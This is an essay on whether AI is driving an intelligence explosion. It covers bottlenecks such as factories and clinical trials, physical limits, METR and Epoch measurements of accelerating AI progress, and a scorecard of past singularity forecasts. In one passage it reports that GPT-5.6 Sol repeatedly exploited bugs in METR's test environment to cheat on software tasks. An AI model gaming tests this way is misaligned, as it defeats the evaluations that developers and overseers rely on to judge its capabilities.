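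Building chip factories accounts for much of the time in hardware development that faster design would not save. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. If a new kind of chip took two years to design and its factory then took three and a half years to build, a machine that designed the chip instantly would make the whole process only about 1.6 times faster. A new design that suits an existing factory avoids most of this delay, but the first batch still takes about three months.

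Data centres need electricity, which requires grid connections and often new power stations and transmission lines. Data centres also need permission, and an AI that is better at designing machines does not make local residents more willing to accept them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

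In medicine, clinical trials and approval can take up most of the time needed to develop a drug. Suppose development takes twelve years, including seven for trials and approval. If machines did everything else instantly, it would still take seven years, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Some trials can't go much faster, however well organised, because measuring five-year survival takes five years. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but the harmful use is faster because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, deliver and administer each dose of vaccine.

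Software has fewer such steps. The design of a program is also the finished product, copying it costs almost nothing, and a computer can often test it in minutes. A battery, a bridge or a drug has to be made before anyone can be sure that it works, so the acceleration in "technology of all kinds" that Markoff describes is much harder to reach than an acceleration in AI.

Training can also slow software improvement. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and Ord's generation time cannot fall below that if every round of improvement requires training a new model from scratch. Developers can instead improve an existing model repeatedly, and more efficient training would shorten the run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either method can help.

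A similar limit applies when AI is good at improving only some parts of a system. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a two-stage training process. If AI makes the second stage almost free but cannot improve the first, the total cost cannot fall below that of the first stage. Progress then comes in what they call a growth spurt, which looks like the start of an explosion until there is little left to improve in the second stage. They think AI will probably bring the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

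The best reply to these arguments is that machines could speed up the slow steps too. In the 100-day project, if machines also did the remaining ten days' work twice as fast, the project would take 9.5 days, about 10.5 times faster than before. That is a bigger gain than if the other 90 days' work took no time but the ten days stayed the same. People and machines would therefore have a strong reason to work on whatever was slowest. Robots could build and run factories, simulations could replace some laboratory tests, and choosing experiments better could reduce the number needed.

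Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek in which growth becomes explosive if software and hardware research are both automated fast enough, even though some tasks resist automation. Slow steps therefore need not, in principle, prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

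Slow steps can also run side by side. A hundred clinical trials take no longer than one if there are enough patients and doctors, so after an initial wait of several years, a hundred times as many drugs might arrive every year. Running projects in parallel helps much less when each one depends on the result of the last, as when researchers use one experiment to decide what to try next.

The Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Fitting 20 years of work into one year requires that no more than 5 per cent of it stay at the old pace, even if everything else takes no time. For one month, the limit is about 0.4 per cent. That seems possible for software and mathematics. In medicine or energy, laboratories, factories and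 regulation would have to change radically before the acceleration could reach full speed.

### Physical limits

Returns to research must eventually fall below 1, because no computer can improve without limit. The remaining room for improvement has to be estimated separately for chips and for software.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Real chips use far more energy than this. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips built with CMOS, the present technology, could become roughly 200 times more energy-efficient than the processors of the time. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach that limit in about 15 years. During an intelligence explosion, they might reach it much sooner.

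This limit applies to one way of building chips. Other materials or designs might go further, and Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information, which it can in principle avoid. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw 700. Nobody can compare the two exactly, but the brain shows that general intelligence can run on little power. If people can't build better chips, they can still build more of them, as long as they have the energy and the factories.

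The limits of software are harder to estimate because no law of physics sets a minimum amount of computing needed to train a mind. Some parts have clear limits. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. Other parts have improved greatly. Cunningham and colleagues say the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold by 2026.

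In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times faster after software quality has doubled about 8.5 times, a roughly 360-fold improvement. That is less than the 700-fold gain in training efficiency since GPT-2, so a limit on software quality need not prevent a large acceleration unless software is already close to it. But the 700-fold gain comes from matching an old, small model, which is easier than matching today's best models. It reflects how inefficient training was in 2019 and is weak evidence of how much improvement remains.

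Physical limits seem to affect where an intelligence explosion would stop more than whether it could start. They rule out the infinities in Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations. Some problems also have to be solved in order, and each step takes time on any physical machine, so adding more workers would eventually stop speeding up the work.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, of METR, and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it stands. In the 15 September 2026 version of their paper, they examine whether AI has reached a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Full automation alone does not guarantee this acceleration. It is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in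 finite time.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the research effort behind it had both been growing about threefold a year.
- **The effect of software efficiency on capability.** Multiplying efficiency by e, about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to the index.
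- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is how much more research a company gets done when its models gain one point, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

The product has to exceed 1, so the missing quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model one point better would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have raised research productivity by that much.

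To get a rough answer, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Code in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent.

Even the 9 per cent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think that staff overestimated the gain, and because labour is only part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest point may be worth more than the first. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the models had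 become much more useful to it.

The conclusion is also sensitive to the return to research. If the return were 1.8 instead of 1, which is within the range that Ho and Whitfill found, and the fourfold gain were real, the loop would be just strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, so the comparison only indicates how uncertain the result is. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

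Their result is compatible with the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic. AI can give research a large boost while the company is still adding staff and chips. That boost may fade if the company stops adding them, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would continue.

Chan and colleagues, writing two weeks later, reached a similar position but put more weight on the possibility. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. They see a "coherent pathway" to a software explosion that is consistent with the evidence, and say that the gains from AI are probably approaching the necessary level but have not reached it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this last claim, so the two papers should not count as separate measurements. Several of the authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of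 Anthropic, work for companies trying to automate AI research. They probably know things that outsiders don't, but they also have an interest in the subject seeming important.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report figures that would settle much of the argument, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier first step, which is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would show whether managers think extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

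A self-sustaining acceleration might be narrower than the one Markoff described. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research for the acceleration to sustain itself. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and games while making slow progress at work whose results are hard to check. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in both kinds of capability. The acceleration could still spread to broad capabilities. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

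## Has technological change sped up?

Markoff's forecast of a vast acceleration contains three claims that we can test separately: the rate of technological improvement rises, machines that design machines cause the rise, and the rise spreads to technology of all kinds. There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up, but the evidence that AI is a cause of the speedup is recent and comes mostly from one company. Outside AI research, people and machines now find software flaws and prove theorems much faster, but economic statistics up to mid-2026 show nothing unusual.

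Steady doubling, however fast, does not count as acceleration. The doublings have to take less and less time.

### Time horizons

METR measures AI ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. With task length on a logarithmic scale, a curve of this kind has the form

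p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent goes with a four-hour horizon at 80 per cent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent has an even chance of success across two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

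*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly 3.3-fold a year. It also suggested that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold a year. METR corrected an error in its measurements that March. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or about sevenfold a year. The estimates for recent years are all faster than the earlier trend, but by different amounts.

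The values listed by the newsletter Understanding AI include about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment so often that its horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considers none of these values reliable.

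In November 2026, Globaia still put the frontier time horizon at roughly 17 hours, using data that ended in April. Time horizons show an acceleration around 2024, but these data cannot show whether progress sped up again later in 2026.

They also give little indication of what shape the curve will take. METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better, but the comparison used only models released up to March 2025. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the faster trend to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. AI companies had been devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to it. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is too large to keep multiplying.

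### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, so it does not depend on a supply of very long tasks. If one model has taken both an easy test and a hard one, its scores show how much harder the second test is. Epoch AI uses these overlaps to jointly estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model. It can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common. The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks and now uses more than 50.

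Epoch scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to steady exponential growth in time horizons, and the index shows acceleration only if the line gets steeper.

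Epoch AI calculated from data up to late 2025 that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At five points per doubling, 15 points a year means that time horizons double every four months, which is close to Globaia's figure. Epoch advises caution about scores from before 2023, so the acceleration is more certain than its size. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024.

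Both changes came around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, the frontier has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, while models not trained to reason this way have improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That looks like one change of pace followed by steady growth. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

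The latest score may depart from the trend line. Globaia puts the frontier at 174 in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, released about 15 months earlier, which works out to 19 points a year and puts the score roughly six points above the trend. One model is not enough to establish a new trend, and Epoch's revisions can move earlier scores by a few points.

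### Did AI cause the faster progress?

AI can't have caused much of the acceleration in 2024, since it still brought engineers no clear benefit in early 2025. Progress sped up because people had found a better way to train models. Researchers in many fields have found better methods without starting a feedback loop.

Anthropic tests whether AI has accelerated progress. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. This is a demanding test, since the doubling must both last and be caused by AI. In the same card, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate was 1.7 times in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 times in METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

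METR got its figure by fitting two lines to the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Thezvi concedes that, with only the public models, a sceptic could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed.

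Anthropic's September finding and METR's November finding are compatible. METR estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used that estimate to calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

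Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier and may explain part of the change. When METR added other companies' models to the calculation, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025, but it is too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would have inflated their starting scores. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

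Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. In the statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. The company has made other similar public statements, including Amodei's remark in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen.

More money and more chips could also explain faster progress. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies can spend that revenue on chips, staff and experiments. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano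 and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Naam takes their work to mean that rising inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration, though this leaves open how much AI contributed.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause at Anthropic, but it did not rule out more staff, more experiments or a research idea that happened to work well. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

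Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, it might have been a single jump rather than the start of a feedback loop. The newsletter Scheme points out, in a response to METR that Globaia summarises, that the data so far fit both explanations. Scheme also suggests that a single larger training run could have produced much of the jump, in which case the real speed-up would be 1.2 to 1.5 times. A feedback loop would keep making the line on the index steeper, but a year of data from one company is too little to show whether that is happening.

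### Benchmarks and real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these measures exaggerate what AI can do. In September 2026 he argued from OpenAI's records that AI could automate only short pieces of AI research and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. He returned to the subject in November, using a longer series from OpenAI and a similar chart that Google DeepMind had published with its Gemini Argon model.

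The charts show how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths that employees actually gave it. Naam found that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview reaches about four hours at the same success rate. Forecasters infer even longer horizons from newer models' scores on the Epoch index, at 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

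Some of this gap comes from whose times are used for comparison. METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. That could explain a tenfold difference, leaving a factor of three or four. Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result, which can pass every automatic test and still be too untidy to use.

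An 80 per cent success rate is also a harsh standard for real work. If one request in four is impossible or too vague to carry out, even a perfect model succeeds only 75 per cent of the time. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for bad requests and faulty tools, and says the adjustment hardly affects his conclusions.

A horizon can be short and still grow at a rising rate, so its length alone is not evidence against acceleration. Its growth is more relevant, and Naam found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted. As the AI improved, staff may have started giving it harder work of the same nominal length, which would hide some progress. But AI has to do this kind of work to speed up AI research, and the best public data on it do not show the rapid growth that benchmarks do.

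### From more code to more discoveries

Software developers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so an acceleration outside the AI companies should appear early in their work. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported that code output had doubled at one firm. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

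It is risky to infer research progress from the amount of code written. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to do so for Anthropic, whose staff merge eight times as much code as they used to. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher achieves. But he had to assume that each line was as useful and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

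Counting discoveries avoids the problem of deciding what a line of code is worth. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects every public series its researchers could find and looks for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain. The table shows some of these series, including counts of security flaws in cURL, which transfers files, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic.

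| Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August | At least 18 |
| Flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Flaws disclosed by Microsoft | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | Not recorded |
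| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No faster | One small speed improvement |

The increase in newly listed security flaws is too large to be chance, but companies do not attribute most of the increase at Microsoft or in Firefox to AI. Some of it may come from people spending more on looking for flaws. The number of more serious flaws has risen less, and the flaws AI found in cURL were mostly minor. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit rose by only 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 per cent for all newly listed flaws. That gap could narrow, because attackers may take months to exploit a flaw.

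In mathematics, the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on the preprint site arXiv and found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Brand also found that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Lists of open problems are better evidence, because mathematicians drew them up before AI could solve any. Just under two of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list were settled each year from 2019 to 2025. In the next eight months, mathematicians and AI systems settled two more and half of another. An AI-assisted counterexample also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that Stephen Smale chose in 1998.

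In August METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated, which now looks cautious. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October, using an average of about three hours of computing for each. In November thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Both reports come from a newsletter, but the Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If even a fair share of the results stand, mathematical discovery has sped up by far more than any plausible change in the number of mathematicians could explain.

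METR found no speed-up in the improvement of algorithms. It followed seven long-running efforts to make programs faster or better, including the chess program Stockfish, a file-compression contest and a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems. AI has set a few records. The start-up Hiverge used it to cut the training time of a small image classifier by about 23 per cent, but gains of that size had happened before. Since 2010 people have reduced the best known exponent for multiplying large matrices only from 2.3737 to 2.3713, without help from AI.

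This is puzzling for anyone who expects a feedback loop, because AI companies need better algorithms far more than they need theorems. METR was surprised too, since agents had improved on the best known answers to several optimisation problems at trivial cost. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, which would explain why METR found that the public series stayed flat while Anthropic's private progress doubled. Agents may also be worse at improving algorithms than at mathematics. The Decoder reports that in METR's NanoGPT experiment, the best two models made training only about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster.

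AI's effect on medicine will take longer to measure. Clinical trials last for years, so most drugs that regulators approved in 2026 entered trials before any of these models existed. Approvals could not yet show a large effect even if AI had transformed the search for new drugs.

### Productivity

Markoff's "technology of all kinds" should eventually show up in labour productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work. American productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent in 2025, according to an early estimate in Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*. The long-run average is about 2 per cent. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

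Even the 1.9 per cent may have little to do with AI. Tighter immigration policy reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per hour is low, which raised average output per hour without making anyone more productive. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. On that measure, productivity in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2 per cent higher than a year before.

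These figures mostly predate the models that have changed mathematics and security research. But in July 2026, Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* still described productivity growth as fairly robust but nothing amazing. Most people lived much as before, apart from using AI every day. Productivity statistics also respond slowly to new technology, and offices had computers for decades before the boom of the 1990s. Ordinary productivity growth now is therefore weak evidence about the 2030s, but strong evidence that technology in general has not yet accelerated vastly.

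### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied that change had been accelerating even before AI. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, most vaccines and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had mainly seen the development of information technology. Men had also walked on the moon, but he thought little had come of it.

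He accused Singularitarians of taking the curve from the one field where growth really was exponential and applying it to everything else. One of his examples was a brain implant or similar device that sends a person's thoughts to a computer. The best rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts extrapolated that it would match the speed of speech by 2020. They ignored how hard a person had to concentrate to send each bit. Another example was a blood-test chip that takes many more measurements from a single drop, which does not help much if doctors don't know what the measurements mean.

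Nordmann selected his examples too. One reader of the article replied with a list of well over a hundred changes since 1957, including pacemakers, container shipping, satellite navigation and the internet. Another pointed out that Nordmann's illustrated timeline depended on which inventions he included. Child mortality is a particularly awkward measure, because once it has fallen by 80 per cent, even the best medicine can remove only the remaining 20 per cent of the original rate.

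Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen made a fairer comparison by applying one standard to every period. They asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones as about equally important, although research had far more money and people by then. This supports Nordmann against the view that all of science was already accelerating in the twentieth century.

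METR's collection of discovery rates partly answers the charge that the evidence for 2026 is cherry-picked, because it includes the series that showed no acceleration. But METR could only count discoveries in fields with a list of problems or a numerical record, and it notes that most scientists' work cannot be reduced to a number. Fields that are easy to measure are also the ones where AI can check its own attempts, so even a collection that isn't cherry-picked will probably overstate how much science as a whole has sped up. For technology more broadly, METR points to a database of the falling costs of 66 technologies, but the data end in 2013.

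On the evidence so far, Nordmann was right that a trend in computing does not carry over to every other field. But he was too quick to treat computing as a special case with limited consequences, since it has now produced machines that settle problems in pure mathematics. He could infer little about brain implants from a 20-fold improvement in four years because something other than the transmission rate was holding them back. Anyone who extends METR's or Epoch's trend to medicine or energy has to show that machine intelligence is what those fields lack most.

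## When was this expected, and how have the dates fared?

The best-known forecasts of human-level or superhuman machines give dates from the 1970s to the middle of this century, and those with twentieth-century dates were wrong. Forecasts of computing power have been more accurate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap computers to have the power of a human brain in the 2020s, and some now do by his measure of processing speed.

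The table judges each forecast by its own wording, as things stood in November 2026.

| Forecaster | What they predicted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 | Failed |
| McCarthy's laboratory, 1964 | An artificially intelligent machine | About 1974 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Failed |
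| Solomonoff, 1985 | A machine with near-human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics | Roughly 1995 to 2023 | Met in part |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A machine many times as capable as all computer scientists together | About 2036 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware to match the brain, in cheap machines | 2020s | Met for speed, not for memory |
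| Moravec, 1998 | Machines match people at everything | About 2048 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Hardware to match the brain, in supercomputers | 2010 | Met about a year late |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The same, in devices the size of a personal computer | 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A detailed understanding of every region of the brain | About 2025 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computers pass the Turing test | End of 2029 | Open; easier versions passed |
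| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

### Why the early dates failed

Good called 1978 a guess, offered "for what it is worth." He explained his estimate of the cost but not his choice of year. The human cortex, he wrote, has about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals), and future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. Such figures can suggest how big the machine must be, but to estimate a date he would also have needed to know how fast computers were improving and how long it would take to learn to program one.

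By 1965 Good had become more cautious. Vinge quotes his view that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. One failure does not prove such a forecast unreasonable, because someone who gives an event a 51 per cent chance should expect to be wrong almost half the time. However, this was the second time Good had predicted too early a date.

When John McCarthy set up Stanford's AI laboratory in 1964, its researchers told their Pentagon backers that building an artificially intelligent machine would take about a decade, according to Markoff. Twenty years later, a number of AI start-ups collapsed at the start of a period known as the AI winter.

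Moravec blamed the hardware. He wrote that computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. Funding fell and more groups had to share it, so researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Moravec thought it would take 100 million MIPS to match a human brain. By that estimate, the typical AI laboratory of 1978 needed a hundred million times more computing power, which would take 53 years to reach if power doubled every two years.

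If he is right, the mistake was to believe that existing computers were powerful enough and needed only the right programs. Today's language models support his view, since they require enormous amounts of computing. But a modern data centre alone would not have made Good's date correct, because nobody in 1978 knew how to train such a model.

Good was more accurate about what would happen if he was wrong. People might then have to be satisfied, he wrote, with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. Such machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This fairly describes the language models of about 2023. He also thought that people could program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible.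 Language models brought both much closer at about the same time.

### Why hardware was easier to forecast

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points, and to detect edges and motion at each point. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

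Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were evenly matched. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent way to measure how much of Kasparov's brainpower went into chess.

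Moravec converted computing power into a date by plotting how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900 and extending the curve. He chose $1,000 because he thought a humanlike machine would make economic sense only if it cost less than a person.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, came out in 2025 at $1,999, which is about $1,000 in 1998 money. It can do roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. If we count these as instructions, it reaches 100 million MIPS, well before Moravec's deadline of 2030. But Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. The card has 32,000 megabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of that.

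Kurzweil made similar forecasts but usually put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by the end of 2010, and Japan's K computer passed it in 2011. His forecast for personal computers was less accurate. A leading home graphics card of 2020 managed about 36 trillion operations a second, and his figure for the brain is nearly 300 times that.

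Even large errors in estimating the brain's computing power have a limited effect on forecasts like these. If available computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. If it doubles every two years, the date moves by about 13 years. Software has had no such long and steady trend, and nobody knew how much software progress a humanlike mind would require.

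Kurzweil's plan for the software was to copy the brain's methods. He noted that brain scans were doubling in detail every year and expected that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region works, but they still do not. Developers made today's most capable AI models mainly by training neural networks on text and then on problems with checkable answers. If Kurzweil's 2029 forecast comes true, it will probably be through methods he did not expect.

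Moravec misjudged how people would use the hardware. He saw that the largest supercomputers would be powerful enough for a human mind within a decade, but thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make "one ersatz-human" when millions of people were available, so he expected AI research to wait for cheap computers. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data centres for AI. They do so because, as Moravec himself pointed out in the same article, developers can train a program once on a large computer and then copy it to any number of smaller ones, which gives a company millions of workers for its money instead of one.

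### The dates still open

Vinge first wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge also extrapolated from hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate at the time that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Vinge expected many false starts in software, so he thought machines would probably need to be substantially more powerful than brains before anyone succeeded. Events have roughly followed the order he expected. Current models are superhuman at some tasks, but with about four years left in his window, they do not yet meet his standard of a mind that surpasses ours in general.

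Solomonoff gave intervals between milestones instead of calendar years. He thought a general theory of problem solving was most likely to take 2 to 25 years from 1985. Five or ten years after that, machines could usefully improve themselves and learn from almost any English text. A machine with near-human problem-solving ability would follow in "only a few years more". If a few years means three, that machine was due between 1995 and 2023.

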